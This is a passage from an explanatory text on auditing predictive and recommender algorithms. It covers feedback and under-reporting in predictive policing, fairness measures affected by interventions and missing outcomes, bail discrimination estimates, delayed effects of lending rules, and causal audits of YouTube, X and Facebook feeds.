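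To test for feedback, a department could assign each division to one of two versions of the model for several months. One version would learn from all incidents and the other only from those residents reported. If patrols became increasingly concentrated under the first version but not the second, the likely cause would be the incidents police discovered themselves.

### Hit rates in Plainfield

Patrols can also make a forecast look wrong by preventing the crime it predicted. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) avoided this problem by using data from Plainfield, New Jersey, where police bought Geolitica's software but said they never actively used it to direct patrols. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software produced 23,760 predictions, each for one type of crime in a small box during a shift of almost 12 hours. Officers went to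 only 129 of the boxes during the predicted period, which the police said was a coincidence, and The Markup excluded those predictions.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141* |
| Crimes on record | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Predictions that came true | 0.6% | 0.1% |

*Before excluding 37 visited boxes.

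The software anticipated 34 of 336 crimes, or 10%, across all the crime types it predicted. The Markup judged this only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

The low share of correct predictions partly reflects the large number of predictions the software made. With 139 robberies and assaults and 5,722 predictions, even software that anticipated every crime once would have been right only 2.4% of the time. The share of crimes anticipated is easier to interpret, but auditors should compare it with the result of a simple alternative, such as sending the same number of patrols to last year's busiest blocks.

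Because police hardly used the predictions, Plainfield gives a rare estimate of accuracy without intervention, but no evidence about feedback, which requires patrols to follow the forecasts. The 44 visited boxes for robbery and assault had no matching crimes, but this does not show that the visits deterred anyone, because at a rate of 0.6% an auditor would expect only 0.25 matches. The crime reports also did not record whether an officer or a resident had reported each incident.

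In a city where police acted on the software's predictions, The Markup's method would have the same weakness as judging a clinical model only on untreated patients, because officers would probably visit the boxes they considered most dangerous.

Large collections of accuracy scores have similar limits. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* describes more than 36,000 performance scores from models at Avon and Somerset Police in England. An independent analyst found that some appeared to show "genuinely poor predictive performance". Those scores are a good reason to investigate the models, but even a high score may not show that a model predicts crime accurately if the score compares forecasts with police records. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, is examining about 100 AI tools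 already in use. For each one, it needs to ask how police learned about the outcomes the tool predicts.

### Surveys and emergency calls

Victim surveys ask a sample of residents about crimes against them, including those they didn't report to the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite 2018 figures from the US survey, in which victims had reported 63% of robberies but only 38% of simple assaults. The survey covers about 95,000 households, but its published results are for the whole country and broad types of area, so they cannot show in which parts of a city victims report less.

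A more detailed survey in Bogotá covered about 10,000 people across 19 districts. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of crime ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%. The figures suggest that Usaquén had about 90,000 victims and Kennedy about 141,000. Only 13% of victims in Usaquén had told the police, compared with 28% in Kennedy, which implies about 12,000 reports in Usaquén and 40,000 in Kennedy. Usaquén therefore had 64% as many victims as Kennedy but only 30% as many reports.

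Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime with these rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on reported crimes alone. The model predicted only 20% as many hot spots in Usaquén as there really were, and 126% as many in Kennedy. On average, a place in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to qualify as a hot spot. The simulation had no patrols, so this bias arose without feedback. A department that removes every discovered incident from its data can therefore still send officers to the wrong places.

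Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth. It did not reliably identify the right places within a district, because the correction multiplies every forecast in Usaquén by 7.7, even if victims report less in some parts of the district than in others. The survey is also too small to estimate that multiplier precisely. If the 10,000 respondents were spread evenly, Usaquén would have about 95 victims in the sample. The 95% interval for its reporting rate would then run from about 6% to 20%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 5 to 16.

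An auditor cannot guess reporting rates from an area's wealth or ethnic makeup. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, and 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Neighbourhood disadvantage had no consistent relationship with reporting.

Emergency calls are more detailed and current than surveys, and they do not require an officer to be nearby. The auditor should use the original call log, because police do not turn every call into a crime record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington that found police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents but reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

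Calls to police can also change when crime does not. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) models crime in Bolivia, making reporting depend on trust in institutions and tracking it separately from the number of victims. If better policing raised the reporting rate from 30% to 40%, calls would rise by a third with no additional crime. An auditor who relies on calls should therefore run the same local victim survey before and after deployment.

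### Sending some patrols at random

Randomly assigning patrols can separate the crimes officers prevent from those they discover. Suppose a department randomly chooses half of 2,000 predicted box-shifts for a patrol. In the half without patrols, residents report 20 crimes and officers discover none. In the half with patrols, residents report 15 and officers discover 12. Patrols therefore raise recorded crime by 35%, even though residents' reports fall by 25%. A hit rate based on all records would be inflated by the crimes officers discovered on patrol, while one based only on residents' reports would be lowered by the crimes patrols prevented.

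These numbers are too small to be conclusive. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, the department would need about 11,000 box-shifts in each group, which would take nine months at Plainfield's rate of 80 predictions a day. The department should also record when residents approach a passing officer instead of phoning, since those incidents would otherwise look like ones the officer discovered.

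The comparison is more reliable for crimes whose reporting depends less on whether police are present. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, focused on serious violent crimes for this reason. Akpinar and colleagues report that such crimes fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. With so few arrests, the patrols probably created little of the data that would justify sending them back. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that patrols guided by predictions reduced crime, so an auditor cannot assume a standard deterrent effect and subtract it.

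To measure crime outside the predicted areas, the department would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places there. It could then estimate the number of discoverable incidents across the city by weighting what patrols find according to each place's known chance of a visit, provided that officers search the same way everywhere. Officers may look less carefully where they expect little crime, so they should not know which patrols are random.

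Random checks are harder to justify when the police action is intrusive. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI scans licence-plate data and flags vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. Records of those stops could show how often officers found an offence, but not how many offenders the system failed to flag. Stopping drivers at random would help to estimate that number, but it would mean stopping people whom nobody suspects. A less intrusive test would hide the flags from officers for a period and compare flagged with unflagged vehicles among those they stopped for other reasons. The result would apply only to the kinds of driver whom officers already stop, but the flags could not have influenced who was stopped or how thoroughly officers searched.

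## Comparing groups when the model changes their outcomes

Auditors often check whether a model works as well for one group of people as for another. This comparison can mislead if using the model changes outcomes more in one group, or if outcomes are missing more often in one group. If an organisation adjusts its model to remove an apparent difference that arose this way, it can make the model work less well for one group than for the other.

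### Which fairness measures depend on outcomes

Four measures are common:

- Equal approval rates, also called demographic parity, means that the model selects the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, means that sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group.
- Equal predictive values means that flagged people are equally likely to be true cases in each group, and unflagged people equally likely to be non-cases.
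- Calibration within groups applies a similar idea to risk scores. Among people with a predicted risk of 20%, one in five should have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

An auditor can check the first measure from the model's decisions alone. The other three also require outcomes.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 would suffer some harm without help. In each group the model flags 70 of those 100 and 70 other people. Staff help everyone the model flags, which averts half of the harms among flagged people in group A and none in group B.

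| | Either group, without help | Group A, with help | Group B, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| People harmed | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 54% | 70% |
| Specificity | 92% | 89% | 92% |
| PPV | 50% | 25% | 50% |

On the recorded outcomes, the model seems less accurate for group A by every measure, although it identified risk equally well in both groups. The serious inequality is that the help benefited only group A. An auditor can see this only by comparing the number of people harmed in each group with the number who would have been harmed without help.

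If a regulator required equal recorded sensitivity, the organisation could comply by flagging about 82 of the 100 people at risk in group A. Half of those 82 harms would not happen, so 41 of the 59 recorded harms would be among flagged people, a recorded sensitivity of 70%. The model would then miss 18 people at risk in group A and 30 in group B.

### Models that pass a fairness test only before deployment

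Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, analyse this problem for a population that stays exactly the same, so that deployment changes only how people make decisions. For a given kind of person, the observed rate of the outcome is

(1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁,

where π is the chance of receiving the intervention, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the chances of the outcome without and with it. Deploying a model is supposed to change π. The observed rate then changes too, and so, in general, do the error rates and predictive values. If they change by different amounts in the two groups, a model that was fair by one of these measures no longer is. Approval rates do not change, because they do not involve outcomes.

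In one of their simulations, a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants buy homes, and a loan multiplies the odds by ten. The model uses only income, so at first its predictive values are the same for both sexes. Lenders then approve more applicants with negative predictions, but only from one sex. With the simulation's numbers, raising the approval rate for these applicants from 30% to 90% would cut the share of their negative predictions that come true from 55% to 24%, while the share for the other sex would stay at 55%. The model would then appear unfair because loans helped many more people of the first sex buy homes than it predicted.

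Their other simulated model has equal error rates only because its predictions depend on a random number unrelated to anything else. If lenders approved everyone in one group whom this model favoured, its false positive rate for that group would fall from 31% to 14%. Both simulations use invented numbers, so they show that the problem can occur but not how large it is in practice. Mishler and Dalmasso point out that a model with more influence on decisions can change its own fairness figures more.

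### Defining fairness on potential outcomes

The alternative is to compare each group's predictions with Y(0), the outcome under a baseline action such as giving no help. In the table above, sensitivity is then 70% in both groups before and after deployment. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) defines fairness measures this way and gives the example of a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. Boys who were predicted to fail but passed after tutoring are recorded as false positives, which makes the model's false positive rate higher for boys. The predictions were still correct, because those boys would have failed without the tutor.

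Coston and colleagues prove that equality on observed outcomes implies equality on Y(0) only under a balance condition, which requires the effects of past decisions to cancel out between the groups. This can happen if decision-makers intervene equally often for equally risky people in both groups and the risk under intervention is also the same, but there is little reason to expect it otherwise.

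They also used simulated data to test a standard method for equalising error rates. Treatment cut each recipient's risk by 90%, but 71% of group A received it and only 40% of group B. Before the adjustment, the average predicted risk among people who would have had the outcome without treatment was 50% in both groups. Among recorded cases, it was 42% in group A and 44% in group B. The method removed this two-point gap, but it lowered the average prediction among people who would have had the outcome without treatment to 42% in group A and 36% in group B. The adjustment therefore made the model more likely to overlook people in group B, who were already getting less treatment.

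A similar problem appeared in real data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The researchers used more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline to predict whether a family would be referred again within six months if nobody investigated. The model was poorly calibrated by race when judged on recorded outcomes. Black families were more likely to be investigated, and investigation reduced the risk of another referral. After a doubly robust correction for this, the model was well calibrated for Black and white families.

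These criteria differ from another kind of "counterfactual fairness", which concerns what the model would have predicted if the same person had belonged to a different race or sex. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that this comparison is unsuitable for deciding whether to investigate a child's safety. The child's actual danger matters, whatever it would have been if the child had been of another race. Similarly, a girl may be likely to fail an exam because her earlier teachers neglected girls. If the school treated her as though she had always been a boy, it might refuse her the tutor she needs.

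The main objection to fairness criteria based on Y(0) is that nobody observes it for people who received the intervention. The correction in Allegheny County assumes no hidden confounding, which Coston and colleagues consider reasonable because the records contain most of the information call screeners use. But if screeners rely on unrecorded impressions more for one group than for another, the correction could create a difference between the groups.

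The result can also depend on which action the auditor takes as the baseline. Suppose help would avert half of all harms in group A and none in group B. The PPV might then be 50% in both groups if the baseline is no help, but 25% in A and 50% in B if the baseline is help for everyone. Both results are correct, and as with any estimand, the choice between them depends on the decision the model informs. Staff who want to help the people who would benefit most need to know the effect of the help, because a model can be equally accurate on Y(0) in both groups and still direct half of the help to a group that gains nothing.

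Comparisons based on potential outcomes can also change after deployment. The proof by Mishler and Dalmasso assumes that deployment doesn't change who is in the population or how people would respond to each action. If applicants adapt to a score or stop applying, even a comparison of approval rates can change.

### Missing outcomes and racial disparities in bail

Missing outcomes can produce a false difference between groups even when the model changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose a lender's model flags 70 of the 100 likely defaulters in each group. Staff approve everyone it does not flag, plus a random 80% of flagged applicants in group A but only 20% in group B. The lender then records 56 flagged and 30 unflagged defaulters in group A, a sensitivity of 65%, and 14 flagged and 30 unflagged defaulters in group B, a sensitivity of 32%. If the auditor knows the approval rates, weighting restores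 both figures to 70%. If staff instead selected flagged applicants for unrecorded reasons, the worst-case range for sensitivity will be much wider in group B, because far more of its outcomes are missing.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, faced this problem with records of about 1.46 million arraignments in New York City. They wanted to know whether judges released white and Black defendants of equal risk at different rates. Two defendants were of equal risk if, when released, both would miss court or be rearrested, or neither would.

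Their solution needs only the average risk in each racial group, not this information for each defendant, because the courts assign judges almost at random. The researchers estimate that average by extrapolating from lenient judges, as described earlier. The invented figures below are for one judge.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 820 | 670 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 100 | 160 |
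| Estimated misconduct if all were released | 200 | 400 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 50% | 40% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 90% | 85% |

The raw gap in release rates is 15 percentage points. The gap is 10 points among people who would commit misconduct and 5 points among the others. Since 30% of all these defendants would commit misconduct, the average gap at equal risk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points. This estimate depends heavily on the extrapolated figure for Black defendants. If the true figure were 350 instead of 400, the gap at equal risk would be about 9.5 points.

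In the New York data, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap (62%) remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The main finding held up under several extrapolation methods and different definitions of misconduct. This is strong evidence that differences in risk do not explain most of the gap.

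Many studies instead control for criminal history and type of charge. Doing so here would have reduced the estimated disparity from 4.2 to 3.5 points, but Arnold and colleagues argue that such controls can hide discrimination. If police arrest Black people more readily, for example, a judge who relies on past arrests may detain more Black defendants than white defendants of equal risk. Their own measure includes such disparities but not discrimination that affects the risk itself, such as heavier policing that makes rearrest more likely. A gap of zero would therefore not mean that the bail system was free of discrimination.

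The choice of measure would affect any remedy. In the researchers' simulations, quotas based on their estimates could almost eliminate the disparity at equal risk. Quotas based on the raw gap could overcorrect, leaving a small disparity against white defendants.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extend the approach to algorithmic recommendations. If "qualified" defendants are those who would not commit misconduct, then within each racial group

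share of qualified defendants recommended for release = share of all defendants recommended + c/q,

where q is the share who are qualified and c is the covariance between being qualified and being recommended. An auditor therefore needs four estimates, q and c for each group, and can obtain the overall recommendation rates directly from the algorithm.

### Testing for a fairer alternative

A regulator may also need to know whether the organisation could have used a better model. Under American employment law, for example, a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if another would meet the employer's needs with less discriminatory effect. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* treats this as a question of whether the model is on a frontier. A model is on the frontier if no alternative improves accuracy for either of two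 groups, or fairness between them, without worsening another of these three measures.

Missing outcomes make it hard to locate the frontier, but an auditor can sometimes prove that a model is not on it. The auditor assumes that the current model's decision was correct wherever the outcome is missing, which is the assumption that most favours that model. If an alternative still does better, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

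Suppose a bail algorithm would detain 100 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Judges released 70 of each 100, and ten of those committed misconduct. A proposed alternative would release all 100. Assume, most favourably to the current algorithm, that the 30 defendants the judges detained would all have committed misconduct. The current algorithm would then make 60 errors in each group by detaining people who would have behaved, and the alternative would make 40 by releasing people who would commit misconduct. The alternative is therefore more accurate for both groups, and it is no less fair because their detention rates remain equal. If judges had released only 50 of each 100, with ten committing misconduct, the same calculation would give 40 errors for the current algorithm and 60 for the alternative. The alternative might still be better, but the auditor could not prove it.

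This result covers only yes/no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by equal approval rates. It treats an unnecessary detention as no worse than a mistaken release, which a court may not accept. It also requires every kind of case to have some recorded outcomes of both types. If there is overlap and outcomes are missing at random, the method extends to other measures and includes a formal test for a less discriminatory alternative. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data.

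### How a lending rule affects later scores

All these comparisons take the groups as they are at one time. Lending can also change a group's later prospects, because borrowers who repay improve their credit scores and those who default damage them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, write the average change in a group's score after one round of lending as

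Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x).

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. In the simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. Lending to someone therefore raises their expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds.

Suppose 20% of a disadvantaged group have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance, and the remaining 50% have an even chance. A lender that approves the safest applicants first would produce these results:

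| Share of the group approved | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 56% | +10.5 |
| 84% | 0 |
| 100% | −6 |

If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only above an 80% chance of repayment, so a lender interested only in profit would approve 20% of the group. A fairness rule meant to protect the group would raise its average score more than profit-seeking would if it increased approvals to between 20% and 56%. Between 56% and 84%, the average score would still rise, but by less than under profit-seeking. At 84% it would not change, and above 84% it would fall.

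Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default again cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates for Black and white applicants lowered the average score of Black applicants, but requiring equal rates only among people who would repay did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither requirement lowered the average score, because lenders were more cautious. They also prove that neither requirement is always better for the disadvantaged group. Both are more likely to help that group if a lender underestimates how well its members repay.

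The gains and penalties in these simulations are assumptions, so the results don't estimate how fair-lending rules affected real borrowers. The basic model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. It tracks only the group average. In the example above, approving 50% gives the largest average gain, even though 110 of every 1,000 people in the group would default and lose 150 points each.

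A single parity test doesn't show whether lending will raise or lower a group's average score. A lender that approves 50% of both groups and one that approves everyone would both pass a test of equal approval rates, but the first raises the disadvantaged group's average score and the second lowers it. The auditor would also need to know how a loan changes each kind of borrower's later score.

Regular retraining does not necessarily shrink a disparity. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) retrained a model 30 times on artificial data that responded to it. The model settled at about 89% accuracy for a majority making up 80% of the data and 54% for the minority. A method that gives more weight to cases with large errors reached 69% and 67% in one setting, but lowered overall accuracy from 83% to 68%.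 They had built the data so that this type of model could not serve both groups well. The experiment therefore shows that an unequal model can be stable, but not that retraining caused the inequality.

To measure the long-run effect of a lending rule, an auditor should follow everyone who applied at the start, including people the lender refused and people who never apply again. Suppose 1,000 members of a group begin with a score of 600. One hundred borrow and repay, gaining 75 points each, and another hundred borrow and default, losing 150 each. The group's average falls to 592.5. If the defaulters do not apply the following year, the average among the remaining 900 applicants is about 608, so an auditor who compared each year's applicants would report an improvement.

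The auditor should measure the original group's scores, debts and missed payments at fixed intervals, such as six months, one year and two years, with new random exceptions in each round. To rule out ordinary drift, the auditor also needs to compare this group with similar people whose lender used a different rule over the same period, ideally with branches randomly assigned to the rules.

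## Recommender systems: separating the algorithm's effect from users' preferences

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user, usually by predicting what that user will click on, watch or buy. Companies judge these systems largely by the clicks that follow. But people can click only on what they see, so their clicks depend on what the system showed them as well as on their preferences.

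Suppose a video site shows someone 90 political videos and 10 cooking videos, and the person clicks on one in five of each. The log contains 18 political clicks and 2 cooking clicks. A model trained on those counts will keep recommending mostly politics, although the person likes both subjects equally. An auditor who knows how often the site showed each subject can divide clicks by showings and get 20% for both. The weighting methods described earlier extend this to more complicated logs.

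That correction is not enough if watching changes what people like. After a month of political videos, the person may click on 30% of them and follow several accounts that post more. The new click rate accurately describes the person's current taste, but the system helped create it. To measure the system's effect, an auditor needs to know what the person would have watched, liked or believed under a different system.

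### What each kind of audit can identify

Studies of YouTube have reached different conclusions partly because they made different comparisons, according to Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Some researchers used accounts scripted to follow fixed viewing rules, and found that blindly accepting recommendations led to ideologically biased content. Others studied real people's browsing records, and found that viewing of radical content did not increase over time on average and closely matched what the same people looked at on other sites.

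Neither kind of study could separate the system's effect from people's preferences. The studies using scripted accounts did not compare their results with what a similar person would have chosen to watch. The browsing records showed what people watched but not what YouTube had recommended. Users can supply the missing recommendations by donating a record of them, for example through a browser extension, but there is no record of what those users would have done without the system.

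| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | How the system responds to a chosen viewing history | How people choose among recommendations, and whether the content changes them |
| Donated user data | What real people saw and did | What they would have done under another system |
| Platform experiment | The effect of changing the feed for the people in the experiment | Effects of earlier exposure, and of changing the feed for everyone |
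| Simulation | What follows over many years from assumed behaviour | Whether real people behave that way |

### Bots that copy a real viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined scripted accounts with real browsing records. The research company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers took 24,871 histories of 120 videos each from people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. Histories dominated by far-right channels made up only 1.12% of the sample, so the researchers oversampled them. The main experiment used 125 histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers with low, medium or high far-right consumption.

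For each history, four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules:

- One always took the first video in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

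The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, on a scale with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that continued the real history. In a regression that accounted for earlier viewing, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the first sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video, which is between a fifth and three-fifths of a standard deviation. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more of them would widen it by about 0.04 to 0.06. For centrist viewers the gap was small, with an effect size below 0.2 in the 2023 preprint by Hosseinmardi and colleagues. The gap did not grow or shrink as the bots watched more videos, and another experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

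A second experiment measured "forgetting time", the number of videos someone has to watch after switching from far-right to moderate content before the recommendations look like those of a moderate viewer with no far-right history. The sidebar took about 30 videos, whether the bot had a far-right history of 30 videos or 120. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially for bots with the longer history. Its average leaning became neutral after about 30 videos, but it still included a few far-right videos after 90.

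This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations, when followed passively, were pulling viewers towards the far right in early 2023. It does not apply to phones or to the system before YouTube changed it in 2019. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

The results also depend on how the bots chose videos. Suppose three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video about one time in ten, while a person who always picks the far-right ones will watch nothing else, even though YouTube recommended every video. Under this method, recommendations would appear more moderate than this person's viewing. The average recommendation is more moderate, but the person might have watched fewer far-right videos if the sidebar had not offered any.

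The real histories already reflected YouTube's influence, because people built them while using its recommender. The bot comparison therefore shows what would happen if someone with a given history began to follow recommendations passively, but not what that person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. It also cannot measure persuasion, because bots have no opinions to change. Two bots could see equally partisan videos under two systems, even if one system's videos were far more convincing to people.

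### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

To study persuasion, researchers need to assign feeds to people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

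Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for some chronological users and one that switched it off for some algorithmic users. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who did not in each experiment.

| Outcome | Switched on (95% interval) | Switched off |
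|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the right-hand column was statistically significant. That alone would not prove that switching the algorithm on and switching it off have different effects, because a significant result and a non-significant one can differ only slightly. The researchers' overall index of opinions gives stronger evidence. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off moved it 0.02 in the same direction. If the effect were fully reversible and the same for both groups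 of users, the two changes would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The shares were 27.3% and 21.5% for posts from political activists, and 11.3% and 26.7% for posts from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of account.

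Switching an algorithm off is therefore different from never having used it. Suppose 20% of people would hold some opinion if they had never used the algorithm, 26% hold it after using it for years, and 25% still hold it seven weeks after switching it off. An experiment that switches the algorithm off will measure an effect of one point, although years of use raised the share by six points. When choosing the estimand, the auditor has to specify each person's past feed as well as the present one.

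Even the X experiment probably did not observe people who had never used the algorithm. The algorithmic feed was the default, so many chronological users had presumably seen it before they chose to leave. A platform could come closer to observing such people by randomly assigning each new user's first feed. It could also turn the algorithm on for some people, turn it off later, and measure how much of the effect remains.

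The explanation based on followed accounts is plausible but not proven. People chose their original feeds, and those who chose the chronological one may react differently to the same posts. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed, so the estimates include some people who did not.

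Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party. The changes in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. If he is right, an audit in another country could find the opposite effect.

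### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had suggested that feed algorithms have little political effect. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that this and two other three-month experiments changed what people saw but did not notably affect their political attitudes.

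The X result does not contradict this finding, because switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on opinions at X either. In a statement quoted in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), the Meta project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, had already suggested possible reasons for the Meta result. They said that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people had other sources of information. But the X experiment cannot show that Facebook's algorithm had changed opinions before 2020, because nobody switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and the two platforms promote different content.

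In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise a separate objection about the algorithm that Meta used for comparison. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible, and some of these changes came while the experiment was running. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

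For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's amount by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 units, which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less. This is only an illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods did not match exactly. A surge in false claims about the election could also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

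The objection mainly affects the conclusion that Facebook's usual algorithm reduces misinformation. It explains the unchanged attitudes less well, since nobody knows whether the usual algorithm would have produced a different result. Courthouse News reports that, according to the project's independent observer, Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. The X researchers could not rule out unannounced changes during their experiment, so an auditor of any feed needs a dated record of changes to the algorithm.

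### When the two groups affect each other

Companies often compare recommenders with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to a new algorithm and the rest to the old one. The comparison can fail if both algorithms learn from everyone's clicks. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They examined a test on a large recommender system in which whole countries were assigned either to an algorithm favouring recent content or to the existing one. Among the countries that kept the existing algorithm, users engaged more with the promoted content where their past viewing overlapped more with that of users in the treated countries. The new algorithm had probably influenced them through the shared data.

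Sharing data in an A/B test can even make the worse algorithm win. Suppose a music service has one recommender that tries out unfamiliar songs and another that always plays the songs with the best record so far. Used alone, the first gets 9 clicks per 100 recommendations. The second gets only 6, because it settles on early favourites and never discovers better songs. In the test, the second recommender can use the first one's discoveries without having to try out songs that people dislike. It might get 10 clicks to the other's 9. The company would adopt it for everyone, and clicks would fall to 6.

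Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this reversal can happen in a simplified model. They measure each algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with always recommending the best item. The regret of an algorithm that never explores grows in proportion to the number of recommendations when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with an algorithm that does explore. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, however, sharing data does not change which one looks better.

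They also propose a warning sign for companies extending a new algorithm to more users. If overall performance falls as the apparently better algorithm gets a larger share of users, the test was probably wrong about which algorithm is better. In the music example, the average might fall from 9.5 clicks when half the users have the second recommender to 8 when 95% do.

Several designs reduce the bias, but each has a cost:

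- Each algorithm can learn only from its own users. Both then have less data, and one may suffer more than the other, especially if its group is smaller.
- The company can assign groups of users with similar tastes to the same algorithm. Some influence will remain if the groups overlap.
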